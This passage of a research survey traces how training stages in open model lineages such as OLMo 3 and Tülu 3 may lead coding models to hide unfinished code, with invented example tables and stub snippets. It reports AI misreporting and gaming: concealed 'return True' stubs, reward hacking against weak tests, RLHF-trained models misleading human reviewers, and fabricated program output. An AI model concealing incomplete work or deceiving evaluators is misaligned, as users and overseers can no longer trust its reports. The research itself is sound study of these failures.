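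In the two main lines, the reinforcement learning stage also contains something close to preference tuning. About a fifth of Think's prompts and 29% of Instruct's are general chat, and a language model scores the answers to these from 0 to 1. A rise in concealment between Instruct-DPO and Instruct could therefore come from this judge and not from weak tests. RL-Zero-Code avoids the problem, but it may exaggerate what tests do in a normal training run. Ettinger and colleagues found that models trained on one domain earned higher training rewards than models trained on the mix, without doing better on outside benchmarks, and they suggest that mixing prevents some reward hacking. (They made this comparison for maths, instruction following and chat, but not for code.)

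### Other open lineages

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an older recipe from the same institute, meant to close the gap between open and closed post-training. The recipe's data and tools are public. The 8B version starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not disclosed. Researchers can compare the training stages after the base model, as others have done for expressed confidence, but they can't check how many concealed stubs were in Llama's pretraining data.

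OLMo 2 used the Tülu 3 mixture for SFT, on a base model whose training data is public. If concealed stubs increased by a similar amount at SFT in both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the shared examples would be a more likely cause than either base model. OLMo 2's reinforcement learning did not include code, so if concealed stubs became more common at that stage, tests that accept wrong programs could not be the reason.

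Most open lineages have DPO before reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell whether a change at the last stage comes from the method or from being last. Apertus 1.5, an 8B model, has a different order. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) lists the model's public checkpoints as base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. If warnings about unfinished code disappear at DPO in both OLMo 2 and Apertus, the position of the stage can't explain it.

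AMD's Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion of them for each token. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe separate checkpoints from the end of pretraining, midtraining, context extension, SFT and DPO. In the last step, the developers applied reinforcement learning for instruction following and then trained the model to imitate several teacher models on its own attempts. They list only one checkpoint for both, so a change at this step could come from either kind of training.

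### What subtraction can and cannot separate

Let *m*(*C*) be the value of some measure, such as the concealment rate, for checkpoint *C*. The stage difference is the measure after a stage minus the measure before it:

Δₖ = *m*(*C*ₖ) − *m*(*C*ₖ₋₁)

The differences along a lineage add up to the total change, because each value in the middle is added once and subtracted once:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ = *m*(*C*ₙ) − *m*(*C*₀)

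OLMo 3 7B Instruct, for example, scores 20.0 on LiveCodeBench after SFT, 18.8 after DPO and 29.5 after reinforcement learning. The score changes by −1.2 points with DPO and +10.7 with reinforcement learning, for a total gain of 9.5. The differences between any three scores add up this way, so the sum is not evidence that reinforcement learning would add 10.7 points on its own.

For confident incompleteness, each stage difference can be split further. Let *I* be the share of incomplete answers and *K* the concealment rate, with a bar for the average of the values before and after the stage. Then:

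Δ(*IK*) = *K̄* Δ*I* + *Ī* Δ*K*

In the invented lineage from the previous section, confident incompleteness rose by only 0.02 between base and SFT. By this formula, finishing more tasks lowered it by 0.08 and concealing more failures raised it by 0.10. At the next stage, these effects were −0.14 and +0.12.

Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the objective, which is the rule for how training uses the data. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7B checkpoint that scored 67.0 on LiveCodeBench and trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B. The score fell to 55.1 when they used SFT to train the model to imitate these answers, but rose to 72.6 when they used DPO to train it to prefer the same answers over those of Qwen3 0.6B. DPO also used the rejected answers, so the data wasn't exactly the same in both cases. Someone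 who compared only the DPO checkpoint with the original might have concluded that the larger model's answers were good examples to imitate.

The stages also overlap in method. OLMo 3's SFT filters ran test cases on code answers, so a weak test could have let a concealed stub into the SFT examples before reinforcement learning began.

Nor does subtraction separate a stage's own effect from its dependence on earlier stages. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the 7B Think model both before and after DPO:

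| Starting point | LiveCodeBench before RL | After RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.8 | 70.7 | +2.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.1 | 73.4 | −1.7 |

The same method helped from one starting point and hurt from the other. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, and the team selected the training problems separately for each starting point, so differences this small could be partly noise. Still, a published lineage contains only one of the two paths, and its stage difference would not show how the method works from the other starting point. In an extreme case, one stage might create a behaviour that appears only after a later stage, and the whole behaviour would then show up in the later stage's difference.

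A lineage usually contains only one run of each stage, so chance in training may also contribute to a difference between checkpoints. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether models adopt features of their users' dialects. They repeated OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage with 60,000 extra pairs, about a third of the data, that rewarded doing so. Four runs of this recipe raised their measure by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027 over a control. A researcher with only the first run would have estimated an effect about three times as large as in the others.

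Developers also choose which checkpoint to release. The OLMo 3 team trained candidates with different learning rates and amounts of data, then chose among them using benchmarks and informal "vibe tests". In those tests, the team almost always preferred the Instruct candidates with shorter, more direct answers. Warnings make answers longer, so this preference could have favoured a candidate that gave fewer of them, even if no training example taught it to leave them out.

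Comparing several lineages gives some protection against accidents of this kind. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had models from seven lineages play cooperation games and calculated the differences within each lineage before averaging. Showing the models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models and 8 points after SFT. The drop was larger after SFT in six of the seven lineages, so one unusual model can't explain the difference. But the lineages are not fully independent when developers reuse one another's data. The OLMo 3 entry compares Base directly with Instruct-SFT, so the step labeled SFT in the table combines two rounds of SFT.

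### Following each task through a stage

Averages also hide which tasks changed. Suppose that 100 coding tasks go through a training stage in two lineages, and that every answer is complete, incomplete with a disclosure, or incomplete and concealed. (The numbers are invented.)

| Before → after | Lineage A | Lineage B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete → complete | 50 | 40 |
| Complete → concealed | 0 | 10 |
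| Disclosed → complete | 10 | 20 |
| Disclosed → disclosed | 10 | 10 |
| Disclosed → concealed | 10 | 0 |
| Concealed → concealed | 20 | 20 |

Both lineages start with 50 complete answers, 30 disclosed failures and 20 concealed ones, and end with 60, 10 and 30, so the concealment rate rises from 40% to 75% in each. In lineage A, the model stopped warning the user on ten tasks that it still can't do, as the preference explanation predicts. In lineage B, the model learned to finish twenty tasks that it used to flag. Its ten new concealed failures are all stubs that replaced working programs, as might happen if weak tests rewarded shortcuts.

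Some tasks will change category even if training did nothing, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If a checkpoint conceals its failure in half of its attempts at a task and discloses it in the other half, two attempts will fall in different categories half the time. Researchers can estimate how many changes to expect without training by sampling the earlier checkpoint twice and counting the changes between the two samples. A training stage affects category changes only to the extent that it produces more than this baseline, or different ones.

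Some changes may not show up in the answers. If neither checkpoint writes a disclosure in 200 attempts, the measured difference between them is zero, even if training made disclosures ten times less likely. Kou and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how a training stage changes the probability of prewritten replies. They took ten open lineages, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and compared pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in Standard English. After DPO, the models' own replies contained almost no features of African American English or Singlish, and less British spelling than before. But after adjusting for each reply's probability before DPO, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten lineages.

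The same method would work for stubs. A researcher could write two answers that omit the same logic, only one of which has a comment admitting it, and calculate how each training stage changes their relative probability. The adjustment would matter here too. In OLMo 2 32B, the unadjusted result had the opposite sign because DPO raised the probability of replies that were unlikely under the earlier model. The method also measures only answers that a researcher wrote, which the model might never produce on its own.

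### Three behaviours traced through the stages

No published work measures confident incompleteness along one of these lineages, but three studies of other behaviours show how much such comparisons can reveal. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how varied a model's answers are, using 13 OLMo 3 7B checkpoints and 15 tasks, including three coding benchmarks. Every model gave 16 answers per prompt under the same sampling settings. The main measure compares the meanings of the answers, so two answers that differ only in wording count as nearly identical. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

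| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, while Think-SFT kept 38%. Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT and had 62%, so its own round of SFT raised diversity by 24 points. The −38 in the SFT column compares Instruct-SFT with the base model, so it doesn't measure the effect of that round alone.

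Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where diversity is lost. Their comparison is consistent with that but doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The two lines use the same methods with different data. Think-SFT imitated the reasoning of two teacher models, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. But the lines also have different starting points at every stage, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that part of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had already lost its diversity.

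The RL-Zero result supports the firmer claim that reinforcement learning removes little diversity when it starts from the base model. It can still remove a lot in other cases. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the last stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity, although that stage removed only 5% on average.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think models give similar answers because they reason before answering. They inserted an empty reasoning block to make the models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 32% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but diversity didn't recover, so the change was in the weights and not in the format of the answer. A similar test could show whether a Think model's reasoning affects how often it discloses that its code is unfinished.

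Finally, they separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the lost diversity remained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, compared with 83% on an instruction-following benchmark. Much of the apparent loss on MBPP therefore came from models making fewer mistakes.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study of risky choice, shows the limits of comparing the final checkpoints of two training branches. The researchers asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between gambles in three pairs. They varied the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, the kind of explanation requested, and whether the model saw the probabilities or a list of past outcomes. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an agent that always maximises its expected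 payoff, while the correlations for their conversational counterparts were below 0.5. In OLMo 3 7B, Think's choices were also closer to the maximiser's than Instruct's were.

Ge and colleagues compare pairs of open models like this one and suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference. The OLMo pair is weak evidence for that. Think is two training stages past Think-SFT and Instruct is three, and any of those five stages could matter. Instruct also inherits Think-SFT's training in mathematical reasoning, and its own reinforcement learning used 64,000 maths problems, compared with about 30,000 for Think, although the problems for Instruct were easier. A more obvious difference is that Think reasons before it answers. Turning that reasoning off, as Karouzos and colleagues did, would help to separate its effect from that of the maths training.

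The limit on response length could also affect the results. Ge and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens and calculated choice rates only from valid answers. OLMo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens on their reinforcement learning problems, so some of Think's answers may have been cut off even on these simpler questions. If that happened often, the results would describe only the cases where Think reasoned briefly.

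Laubrock's study comes closest to identifying a cause, because it adds a training experiment to the comparison of checkpoints. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, using the same plain prompt before and after post-training. The measure *d′* is zero when a model can't tell the two apart and negative when it tends to mistake each for the other. Post-training lowered *d′* by an average of 0.34 across six model families. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still separate the texts well, so the models had the information but their answers didn't reflect it.

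On textbook summaries, most of the change came at SFT. OLMo 2's *d′* fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT, then rose slightly to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. Apertus's *d′* fell from +0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and stayed near zero through the later stages. Since the later stages come in a different order in the two lineages, this is good evidence that neither DPO nor reinforcement learning was needed for the drop on this task.

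The OLMo 3 results need the same correction as the diversity figures. On newspaper articles, *d′* was +0.60 for the base model, +0.08 for Think-SFT and −0.28 for Instruct-SFT. Laubrock reports a fall from +0.60 to −0.28 for the Instruct line, but more than half of that fall came from the reasoning examples in the first round. Moving the question in front of the text also changed the individual effects of post-training by 0.30 on average, when their average size was 0.43. A difference of this size measured with one prompt could therefore be partly due to that prompt.

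None of these differences could show whether the examples in SFT were responsible, so Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 7B base model again, using the same 20,000 conversations from the Tülu 3 mixture and the same objective in every run. Some runs added 1,994 judgments about who wrote a news article, labeled correctly, at random, or according to a stereotype about formal writing. Other runs added either nothing or an unrelated question about the same articles. Each condition had three runs, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance.

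Adding correctly labelled judgments of authorship to the training data improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On short chat messages, it made the model sort human and AI texts the wrong way round, because features that suggest an AI author in the news can suggest a human one in a chat. The added examples caused the difference, even though they made up only 9% of the training data, since the starting model, the objective and the other conversations stayed the same. The experiment can't show that similar examples caused the original fall in OLMo 2, which was trained on the full mixture of 939,344 conversations. But that mixture is public, and researchers could search it for stubs, as Laubrock searched all of it for requests to judge authorship.

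## Does unfinished code in the training data teach models to write unfinished code?

If models write concealed stubs because public code contains them, a base model should write and conceal stubs at about the same rates as its training data. For example, if 10% of the training functions that resemble a given request are stubs, and 60% of those stubs are concealed, meaning they have no TODO comment and raise no error, then the model should write a stub in about 10% of its answers and conceal about 60% of its stubs. Anyone with access to the training data can measure both rates and compare them with the model's output.

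The comparison works only if the researcher samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. In many tests, the model instead picks the most likely token at every step. Suppose 10% of similar functions in the training data contain only `pass`, while the other 90% begin in thirty different ways, each used in at most 5% of the functions. `pass` is then the most likely way to begin, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes it every time. Unfinished code can therefore be much more common in the output than in the data without any further training.

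Base models do write stubs. *StarCoder* (2023), a report on an open model trained on code from GitHub, says that every model it evaluated gave some answers to the HumanEval benchmark that contained only `pass` or the comment "Insert code here". Only the comment discloses that the code is unfinished. When the prompt included a file name from a folder called "solutions" and a comment saying that the correct implementation followed, StarCoder's score rose from 33.6% to 40.8%. This fits the idea that the model predicts what belongs in a particular kind of file, since solution files don't contain the blanks found in exercise sheets. But the same prompt made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, a closely related model, and the scores don't show how many of the extra correct answers replaced stubs.

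*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) finds that "code smells", or signs of poor design, in model-written code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and suggests that the training data is the cause. The correlation could also arise because some tasks are hard for both people and models to code cleanly. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the training data.

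### Removing bad code from a fine-tuning set

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) made such a change in *Quality In, Quality Out*. Their training set paired 4,413,130 Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of open-source code, with the programmers' descriptions of them. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known bad patterns, flagged 219,723 of the functions (4.98%) and found syntax errors in another 37,253.

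They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, once on the whole set and once on a cleaned set without the flagged and faulty functions. The original model and the two fine-tuned models each had to write the same 551,641 functions from descriptions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Flagged functions | Syntax errors | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
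| Before this fine-tuning | 7.09% | 15.45% | 39% |
| Whole set | 5.85% | 7.13% | 51% |
| Cleaned set | 2.16% | 6.68% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of flagged functions by almost two thirds, with no significant change in the HumanEval score. Improta and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 6.37, which covers only the tasks where exactly one of the two models wrote a flagged function. On those tasks, the model trained on the whole set wrote the flagged function about six times as often as the other model. Across all tasks, it wrote flagged functions 2.7 times as often.

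This is causal evidence about fine-tuning because both runs started from the same model and used the same settings. Each condition had only one run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The cleaned set was also 6% smaller, but neither limitation is likely to explain such a large difference.

The experiment provides only suggestive evidence about pretraining, because Improta and colleagues changed only the last data used to train DeepSeek-Coder. The model had already trained on two trillion tokens, mostly code, and learned to follow instructions. The results could even count against a strong role for pretraining, since fine-tuning on clean code lowered the rate from 7.09% to 2.16% while the pretraining data stayed the same. If stubs respond to fine-tuning in the same way, later training on finished programs could remove much of what a base model learned from unfinished ones.

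Models also make mistakes that their training data rarely contains. The most common problems in the output of the model trained on the whole set were method calls without parentheses and `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing, both of which were rare in the training functions. Cleaning seems to have helped here too. The category that contains these problems fell from roughly 47,900 cases to 13,800, based on the totals and percentages that Improta and colleagues report.

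Few of the flagged problems resemble stubs. Of Semgrep's 686 rules, 582 concern security, and many of the others cover problems such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. The duplicated `if` branch comes closest, because the code appears to choose between two actions but does the same thing either way.

Improta and colleagues had also removed some stubs before training either model. They dropped functions that contained only `pass`, and they deleted inline comments so that the model would learn to write only code. Neither training set therefore had any `pass` stubs or TODO comments. But the steps they describe would not have removed a function that contained only `return True`, and if a comment had marked it as unfinished, deleting that comment could have made the function look finished.

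### How many stubs are in code corpora?

No one seems to have published a count of concealed stubs in a pretraining corpus. Improta and colleagues' data preparation gives a loose upper limit for one kind, functions containing only `pass`. They removed tests and these functions together, which reduced about eight million documented Python functions to about seven million. Functions containing only `pass` were therefore at most about an eighth of the original set, and probably much less, since projects tend to have many tests.

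In *Are We Building on the Rock?*, Shi, Mu and colleagues (2022) examined four datasets of functions paired with comments, which researchers use to train models that summarise code. They identified twelve kinds of noise, including empty functions and comments about future development. Between 31% and 66% of each dataset was noisy, but that total includes problems unrelated to unfinished work, such as duplicated code and stray HTML tags.

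One of their examples is `end()`, a Java method with an empty body and a comment that describes it as specifying how an automaton behaves in its end state. A model trained to write code from descriptions would learn from this pair that an empty method can satisfy such a description. But the method may be correct as written, because Java programmers often leave a method empty for a subclass to fill in. Anyone counting stubs has to separate methods left empty on purpose from unfinished ones, which usually requires reading the surrounding code.

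General counts of bad code are even less useful here because they depend so much on the tool. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) reports more than 200,000 smells in CodeSearchNet, a widely used dataset, including unused and commented-out code, neither of which is a stub. Improta and colleagues compare their figure of 5% with earlier work in which the code checker Pylint flagged between 39% and 97% of the functions in three datasets, mostly for bad indentation and long lines.

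Research on "self-admitted technical debt" is closer to the question, but it covers only poor solutions that the programmer chose knowingly and documented in a comment, which excludes a silent `return True`. In *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied 2,863 TODO comments from popular Java projects. Programmers took 166 days on average to remove a TODO, so a snapshot of public code will contain many of them. Wang and colleagues judged 46.7% of the comments low-quality, for instance because they were too vague to act on. A model that imitates such comments would admit that something is missing without helping the user find out what.

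OLMo 3's training data is public, so researchers can properly count the unfinished code in it. About 7% of the pretraining mix, or 409 billion tokens, is GitHub code from a collection called Stack-Edu. This collection favours files with educational value, which may include exercise templates with deliberate blanks. It has only 137 billion tokens, so the model saw the average file about three times. Midtraining added 10 billion tokens from Stack-Edu's better-rated files and another 10 billion from CraneCode, a set of Python files that a language model had rewritten.

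A researcher could sample functions from each source, weighting files by how often they appeared in training, and run a stub detector on them. Searching the stubs for comments and raised errors would then separate disclosed stubs from concealed ones, and people would check some functions from each group. The researcher should count functions with a written description separately, since they look most like a user's request, and compare the share of concealed stubs among them with the share in the base model's output.

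The count should cover the filtered data, because filtering can change the share of stubs that carry a warning. *OpenCoder* (2024) describes rules for cleaning pretraining code, one of which measures how many lines in a file contain phrases such as "your code here", TODO or FIXME. This rule can find disclosed stubs, but using it as a filter removes them and leaves undisclosed stubs in the data. In C++ tests by Mahmud and colleagues, the OpenCoder model still wrote stubs for 41% to 49% of its functions. *Seed-Coder* (2025) instead uses a language model to grade files, partly on whether they have "complete and meaningful functionality". A good grader could reject both disclosed and undisclosed stubs.

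A further problem is that CraneCode's rewriting may change which stubs stay in the training data and whether they carry a warning. It follows a recipe from *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), which keeps Python files that score at least 7 on Pylint and penalises files made up mostly of comments. By default, Pylint takes off points for TODO comments and also for unused arguments, such as an account number in a stub that only returns `True`. The filter could therefore favour stubs with a TODO comment or stubs without one. A language model then rewrites the remaining files. It might finish a stub, keep its warning, or tidy it into a well-documented function that still returns `True`. Comparing the rewritten files with the originals would show which happened most often.

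### Accidental patterns in SFT examples

Even a few hundred SFT examples can have a visible effect. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd habits of Tülu 3 to its 940,000 SFT examples. Developers build an SFT mixture from separate datasets, each meant to teach one skill. If the prompts in one dataset happen to share some wording or format, the model may treat that feature as a cue for the skill, even where the skill doesn't belong.

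About 250 of the examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Tülu 3 later wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models on different versions of the mixture, false denials became less common if they removed some of the corrections, added similar questions with a true premise, or left out a larger dataset that taught the model to push back against users in general.

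Another habit shows more clearly how the amount of data matters. Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase found in more than 100,000 of its SFT examples. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the data, the trained model never used it, so it had not come from pretraining. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mixture. The same test would work for concealed stubs. If a model stopped producing them when its SFT data contained none, the SFT examples would be the likely source.

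Two of the patterns in Tülu 3 are directly relevant to disclosure. Prompts containing "Write a Python function" led the model to reply with code and no introduction, so a warning that the code was unfinished could appear only in comments or errors. The other pattern came from a maths dataset in which prompts often used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of the answers used a Python library called SymPy. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, but it would write SymPy code and then present a made-up result as the program's output, which is closely related to presenting unfinished code as finished. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths problems increased this behaviour by half and lowered the model's accuracy.

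Murray and colleagues followed three such patterns, including the code-only replies, through the later stages of Tülu 3 8B. DPO and RLVR strengthened the patterns in some cases and weakened them in others, and the team found no way to predict which. In general, the patterns did not disappear. The SymPy habit even survived RLVR on maths problems, where it would have cost the model reward whenever the made-up result was wrong. If SFT had taught Tülu 3 to write concealed stubs, the later stages might not have removed the habit either. (This part of the work compares published checkpoints. Murray and colleagues did not repeat DPO or RLVR on models with altered SFT data.)

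These results suggest that the overall share of stubs in an SFT mixture is a poor predictor of their effect. The 250 corrections were less than 0.03% of the data. A few hundred stubs scattered over many kinds of coding request might do little, but the same number could matter if they all came in response to similarly worded requests. A search of the Tülu 3 mixture should therefore report the share of stubs for each type of prompt and count the answers that state that the code is incomplete.

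### Fine-tuning on stubs

A controlled experiment could test this directly. A researcher would take, say, 20,000 coding requests and prepare three answers to each: a complete program, a disclosed stub, and the same stub without the disclosure. For the IBAN request, the disclosed stub might be:

```python
def iban_ok(iban):
    # TODO: checksum missing, accepts every number
    return True
```

The concealed version would have a harmless comment of about the same length, so that the two differ only in whether they warn the user:

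```python
def iban_ok(iban):
    # Takes the number as text and returns a bool
    return True
```

Every training set would contain one answer to each of the 20,000 requests, so all the sets would be the same size. The first would have only complete programs. In the others, stubs would replace 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the programs, and this share is the contamination ratio. There would be nine sets: the complete one, and one for each ratio with each of the two kinds of stub. Three runs on each set would show how much the results vary by chance.

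The researcher should choose at random which requests get a stub, and use the same requests for both kinds. Otherwise the model could learn to leave only certain tasks unfinished. A second version could put the stubs on the hardest requests, since programmers probably leave hard parts unfinished more often than easy ones.

Each trained model would then face two tests. Ordinary tasks would show how often it leaves out code that it could have written, and impossible tasks would show how often it hides a gap that it could not avoid. The results at a ratio of 20% might look like this (the numbers are invented):

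| Training set | Stubs on ordinary tasks | Concealed on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5% | 40% |
| Complete programs | 2% | 70% |
| Disclosed stubs | 18% | 15% |
| Concealed stubs | 19% | 90% |

Without the disclosed stubs, a researcher would see only that training on concealed stubs produced more concealed stubs. The model could have learned to hide gaps, or it could have learned only to stop early and given no warning for some other reason. The disclosed and concealed stubs are missing exactly the same code. In this example, both raise the share of unfinished answers by about 16 points over complete programs, so that increase comes from learning to leave work undone. The model also learned whether to warn about gaps, since concealed stubs raise the concealment rate by 20 points over complete programs and disclosed stubs lower it by 55.

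Training the invented base model on complete programs raises its concealment rate from 40% to 70%, although none of those programs is a stub. All 20,000 training answers lack warnings, and the model writes the same kind of answer when it can't do the task. If a real experiment gave this result, removing every stub from the SFT data would not be enough to prevent confident incompleteness. Developers would also need to add examples of answers that state what is missing.

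Warnings are useful only if they appear on unfinished code. A model trained on stubs labeled as unfinished might also add TODO comments to finished programs, so the researcher should count false warnings on the tasks the model solves.

The different contamination ratios would show whether real data contains enough unfinished code to matter. Improta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with fewer than 700 training functions, in which insecure output rose more than proportionally as more insecure code was added. If stubs had no effect below a ratio of 20% and real SFT data contained 2%, stubs would be an unlikely cause, at least when spread evenly through the data. Smaller effects take more answers to detect. A test would need about 4,700 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between stub rates of 1% and 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

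The absolute number of stubs may matter as well as their share. To find out, the researcher could put the same 200 stubs into one set of 2,000 examples and another of 20,000. In a further run, the researcher could pair those 200 stubs with requests that all contain the same phrase, then test whether the model also writes stubs when the phrase is absent.

None of these runs would test pretraining, because the model would train on the stubs near the end. Testing it with the OLMo 3 team's method for trying out new data would take less compute than pretraining a model from scratch. In a typical trial, the team continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text, then compared the result with a model that had trained on web text alone. Researchers could run two such trials on the same GitHub files, adding a TODO comment in one trial to every concealed stub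 that a detector finds. If the model trained with the added comments disclosed more of its own stubs, then warnings in pretraining data affect whether a base model discloses its stubs.

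## Does preference tuning make models sound surer when they are wrong?

A model that has learned to label its stubs could still come to label them less often during preference tuning if the judge tends to prefer answers without warnings. The size of this effect would depend on the preference pairs and on how the training method uses them. The OLMo and Tülu releases use DPO, whose formula is short enough to work through by hand.

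### What DPO raises and lowers

Take a request *x*, a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*. Let π be the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ its probability under a frozen copy of the checkpoint where DPO started. The loss for this pair is:

Δ = log [π(*w*|*x*) / π₀(*w*|*x*)] − log [π(*l*|*x*) / π₀(*l*|*x*)]

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

The first logarithm is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely than it was at the start. The second is the same quantity for the rejected answer, so Δ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how large Δ must be before the loss becomes small. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by raising Δ.

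Suppose a judge compares two answers to the IBAN request and prefers the polished stub, with only `return True` under a description of the checksum, to this honest partial answer:

```python
def iban_ok(iban):
    # Rearranges the number; checksum not written yet
    s = iban.replace(" ", "").upper()
    s = s[4:] + s[:4]
    raise NotImplementedError("checksum missing")
```

At the start, Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the stub by 2, making it about seven times as likely, and lowers that of the partial answer by 8. Then Δ is 10 and, with β at 0.1, the loss is 0.31. The loss would also be 0.31 if the stub's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the partial answer's by 12. Because the loss depends only on the gap between these two changes, DPO can make warnings rarer without making polished stubs more common. A third kind of answer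 may become more likely instead.

Both answers open with the same line, so its probability cancels out of Δ. Right after that line, one answer continues with a description and the other with a comment about the missing checksum. Training on this pair makes the description more likely relative to the comment. The model uses the same weights for every function it writes, so the change can carry over to other requests.

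The loss lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, which contains a warning, two lines of real work and an error. The label doesn't show which part the judge disliked, or whether the judge just wanted something shorter. Neither answer contains the complete program, so training on this pair doesn't directly make the model more likely to write it.

### Wrong programs that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. For their programming experiment, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B on correct solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward meant to imitate a hurried reviewer. Reviewers in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so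 a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. (An APPS problem has 34 tests on average.)

Ten engineering and computer science students then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. On problems that both models got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs from before the training and 47.9% of those from after it. Their overall approval rate rose by 14.3 points, although the share of correct programs barely changed. They spent slightly longer on the programs from after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise wasn't due to less effort.

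The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to check by reading. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed any of the student's own tests.

This experiment is closer to reinforcement learning with a weakened verifier than to RLHF, because the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, not for matching anyone's preferences. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the model solved more problems and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiment also did not measure whether the model disclosed unfinished work. The model returned only a program, and a wrong program could be a serious attempt with a bug in it.

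Their question-answering experiment is closer to preference tuning. One version took its reward from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. People had three minutes to check each answer against a long passage. They accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the training and 70.2% after, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. The trained model argued for its wrong answers more consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. A coding agent's closing report is also prose that a busy reader has to check, so preference tuning could plausibly change it in the same way.

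### Confidence and calibration

Wen and colleagues needed about 150 hours of human judgment. More recent studies have compared training methods using the model's own probabilities, which take much less effort to collect. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence are correct.

Researchers commonly use three measures to compare confidence with correctness. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

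These measures can disagree completely. Here are two invented models that each get 60% of their answers right:

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers, whereas a confidence threshold of 0.985 would catch every mistake Model B makes, even though Model B is very overconfident. ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including OLMo 3, and found no calibration results.

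They also separate three things that people call confidence: the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. Disclosure belongs with stated confidence and behaviour, because a user can see it. A model may assign a probability of 0.99 to every token of `return True`, and equally high probabilities to the tokens of a comment disclosing that the checksum is missing. A rise in token probabilities therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped warning its users.

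### Confident errors from base model to RLVR

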